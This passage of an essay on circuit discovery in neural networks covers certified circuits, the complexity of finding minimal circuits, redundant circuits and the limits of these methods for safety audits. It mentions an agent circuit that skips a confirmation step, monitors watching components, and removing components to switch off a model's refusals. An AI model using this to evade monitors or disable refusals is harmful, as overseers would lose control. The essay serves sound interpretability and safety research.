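A circuit can also change when someone picks different examples of the same behaviour. *Certified Circuits*, by Anani and colleagues, addresses this problem with a method that works with any discovery program:

1. Make 1,000 random subsamples of the examples, deleting each example with a fixed probability *p*.
2. Run the discovery program on every subsample.
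3. Count how often each component appears in the resulting circuits.
4. Include a component if its share of appearances is reliably above a threshold τ, such as 0.95, and exclude it if its share of absences is.
5. Abstain on every other component, which leaves it out of the circuit.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose *p* is 0.6 and someone replaces one example. In 60% of subsamples the replaced example would have been deleted anyway, so the discovery program sees the same data as before. The change can therefore affect at most 40% of the votes, and a component with more than 95% of them keeps more than 55%, which is still a majority. For *r* insertions, deletions or replacements, the unaffected share is *p*ʳ, so the majority is safe up to

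$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With τ at 0.95, this gives one edit when *p* is 0.6 and 59 edits when *p* is 0.99. The stated confidence is 99.9%.

According to the theorem, a certified component stays certified after the edits, but the proof shows only that the majority vote stays the same. A component could fall from 96% of the votes to 56%, and a rerun on the edited examples would then abstain on it. Another component could rise above the threshold and join the circuit. The proof therefore guarantees that no certified decision reverses, but not that a rerun would return the same circuit.

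Anani and colleagues tested the image classifier ResNet-101 and the language model GPT-2 Small. In each cell below, the first figure is accuracy and the second is the share of components or edges that the circuit keeps:

| Test | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ordinary photographs | 78% | 83%, keeps 70% | 95%, keeps 34% |
| ResNet-101, photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60%, keeps 40% | 94%, keeps 34% |
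| GPT-2 Small, who receives an object in a story | 100% | 100%, keeps 30% | 100%, keeps 13% |
| GPT-2 Small, which year comes later | 100% | 100%, keeps 4% | 100%, keeps 1% |

On ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier, the best certified and ordinary circuits differed in accuracy by no more than about two percentage points. Certification added little computing time in the image tests because the program could reuse each image's scores. For ResNet-101, a certified circuit using 1,000 subsamples took 2.4 seconds per class, compared with one second for an ordinary circuit.

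The ResNet-101 accuracies are a poor measure of how well a circuit explains the network. The researchers tested the crocodile circuit only on pictures of crocodiles, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%. On the photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. The two therefore gave the same answer on at most 13% of these images, which makes the circuits very poor surrogates for the network. They may show which components respond to a concept, but they do not reproduce the network's mistakes, which are often what an auditor wants to understand.

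The guarantees for large numbers of edits to GPT-2 Small, from 42 to 59, also need careful interpretation. Each task had 100 example prompts, and these guarantees came from deleting each prompt with a probability of 0.99. Subsamples therefore contained one prompt on average, and about 37% contained none.

Certified circuits are often smaller than ordinary ones, but Anani and colleagues do not prove that these circuits are the smallest. Abstention could also hide a mechanism. If two components do the same job and the discovery program selects each about half the time, neither reaches the threshold, and the certified circuit omits both.

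### How hard the smallest circuit is to find

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard these searches are for multi-layer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network found in every transformer. In most of the problems below, they removed a neuron by setting its activation to zero.

| Question | Difficulty in the worst case |
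|---|---|
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit for one input | Fast |
| Is there a valid circuit of at most *k* neurons for one input? | NP-complete |
| Is there one for all inputs? | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| How many such circuits are there for one input? | #P-complete, usually harder than finding one |
| Does the output for one input survive the removal of any *k* neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete, but manageable if the group is small |

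Finding a nearly smallest circuit is also hard. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. The difficulty remains even in networks with few layers.

The program ACDC removes components one at a time and runs fairly quickly, so these results suggest that it is unlikely to solve the hard problems. It is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, but these may contain many unnecessary parts. The results are for the worst case, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but say the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

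### When several circuits explain one behaviour

A smallest circuit isn't necessarily the only good one. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this lack of uniqueness perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery and treats it as another case of the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit equally well.

Yavuz summarises two studies of the problem. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues examined networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation, and found that several circuits usually reproduced the same behaviour. In 2026, X. Chen and colleagues found circuits with different structures for the same task in large language models. One of these circuits was very sparse, but none of its edges was indispensable.

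Yavuz's own experiment asked language models questions with two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character?" usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons to see which ones were enough to cause this change:

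| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

In Qwen3-1.7B, four of the 12 neurons were enough for the *Lion King* question. Separate subsets that could each change the answer were more common when the model only slightly preferred the right answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for a slight preference after seeing some of the data.

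This small pilot study covers only neurons that Yavuz had already selected for their effect. The subsets change an answer but don't produce the behaviour by themselves, so they are not circuits in the sense used by Hadad and colleagues. Still, the study shows that a researcher can demonstrate the effect of one group of neurons without learning whether another group could have the same effect.

### The distance to frontier models

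The networks with verified circuits are tiny. The digit classifier has 10,479 parameters, and none of the four networks has more than 72 components to choose from. According to Hadad and colleagues, the best verifiers can handle networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain a major challenge. Yavuz's largest model has 1.7 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter model did not fit in the available memory. Frontier models are generally much larger, though their developers often do not publish their sizes.

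The number of components is also an obstacle. Verifying a digit circuit took about 20 seconds per component. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges in the graph that Anani and colleagues used. If each check still took 20 seconds, which is very optimistic, one greedy pass would take about a week. A search for blocking sets of up to three edges would have to check about 5.7 trillion sets, which would take 3.6 million years on one machine.

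Anani and colleagues' method scales better because it only requires running an existing discovery program many times. They expect it to work on larger language models but have not tested this. Even if it does work on them, it would provide stability but not validity or a smallest circuit.

### Which safety claims need a smallest circuit

Suppose an auditor finds a circuit that makes an agent skip a confirmation step. The developer might remove it, monitor it or cite it as a full account of the behaviour. Each use depends on a different claim:

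| Claim | What would prove it | Does it help to know that the circuit is the smallest? |
|---|---|---|
| These components can produce the behaviour by themselves | A proof that the circuit is valid | No |
| The behaviour stops if the developer removes them | A proof that the rest of the network never shows it | No |
| Every circuit for the behaviour uses at least one component that the monitor watches | A proof that the watched components form a blocking set | No |
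| No other component carries the behaviour | A proof that every valid circuit contains this whole circuit | No |
| The behaviour needs at least ten components | A lower bound on the size of valid circuits | Yes, if the circuit has ten or more |

Minimality settles only the last claim. It might matter if a developer argued that a behaviour is too complex for a few components to produce, but the hitting-set bound could prove this without finding the smallest circuit.

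Proving that a circuit is the smallest possible does not prove that no other component carries the behaviour. In the six-node example, *v*₁ is the only smallest circuit, yet *v*₂ and *v*₄ can produce the same output without it. A search for the smallest circuit leaves out redundant components by design, and these could take over after the developer removes the circuit. Yavuz cites research in which backup attention heads took over when researchers disabled the main ones, and later layers compensated for the loss of earlier ones.

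When validity is monotonic, there is a simpler way to prove the claim. The auditor removes each component of the circuit from the full network, one at a time, and checks whether the rest of the network is still a valid circuit. If it never is, every valid circuit must contain all of these components, so this circuit is also the smallest. A circuit of 12 components needs 12 such checks. A proof of minimality alone does not show that every valid circuit contains these components, because another circuit of the same size or larger might use different ones.

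Without monotonicity, these checks can mislead. Removing *v*₁ from the six-node network breaks the output, which suggests that nothing else can replace it. But an alternative does appear when *v*₃ and *v*₅ are also silent, because they normally cancel *v*₂ and *v*₄. Further training could silence them. An auditor should therefore repeat the search on the rest of the network after removing a circuit, and test the behaviour again whenever the developer changes the model.

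Some safety claims depend on a different minimum, the fewest components whose removal would stop a behaviour. Suppose a developer releases a model's weights and claims that nobody can switch off its refusals by removing fewer than ten components. Finding the smallest circuit for refusing would do little to support this claim, because a circuit of 50 components might fail after losing one. The developer would have to show that the model still refuses after the removal of any nine or fewer components. For a short list of suspected components, a program can try every combination, as Yavuz did with 12 neurons, but the result would not cover components outside the list.
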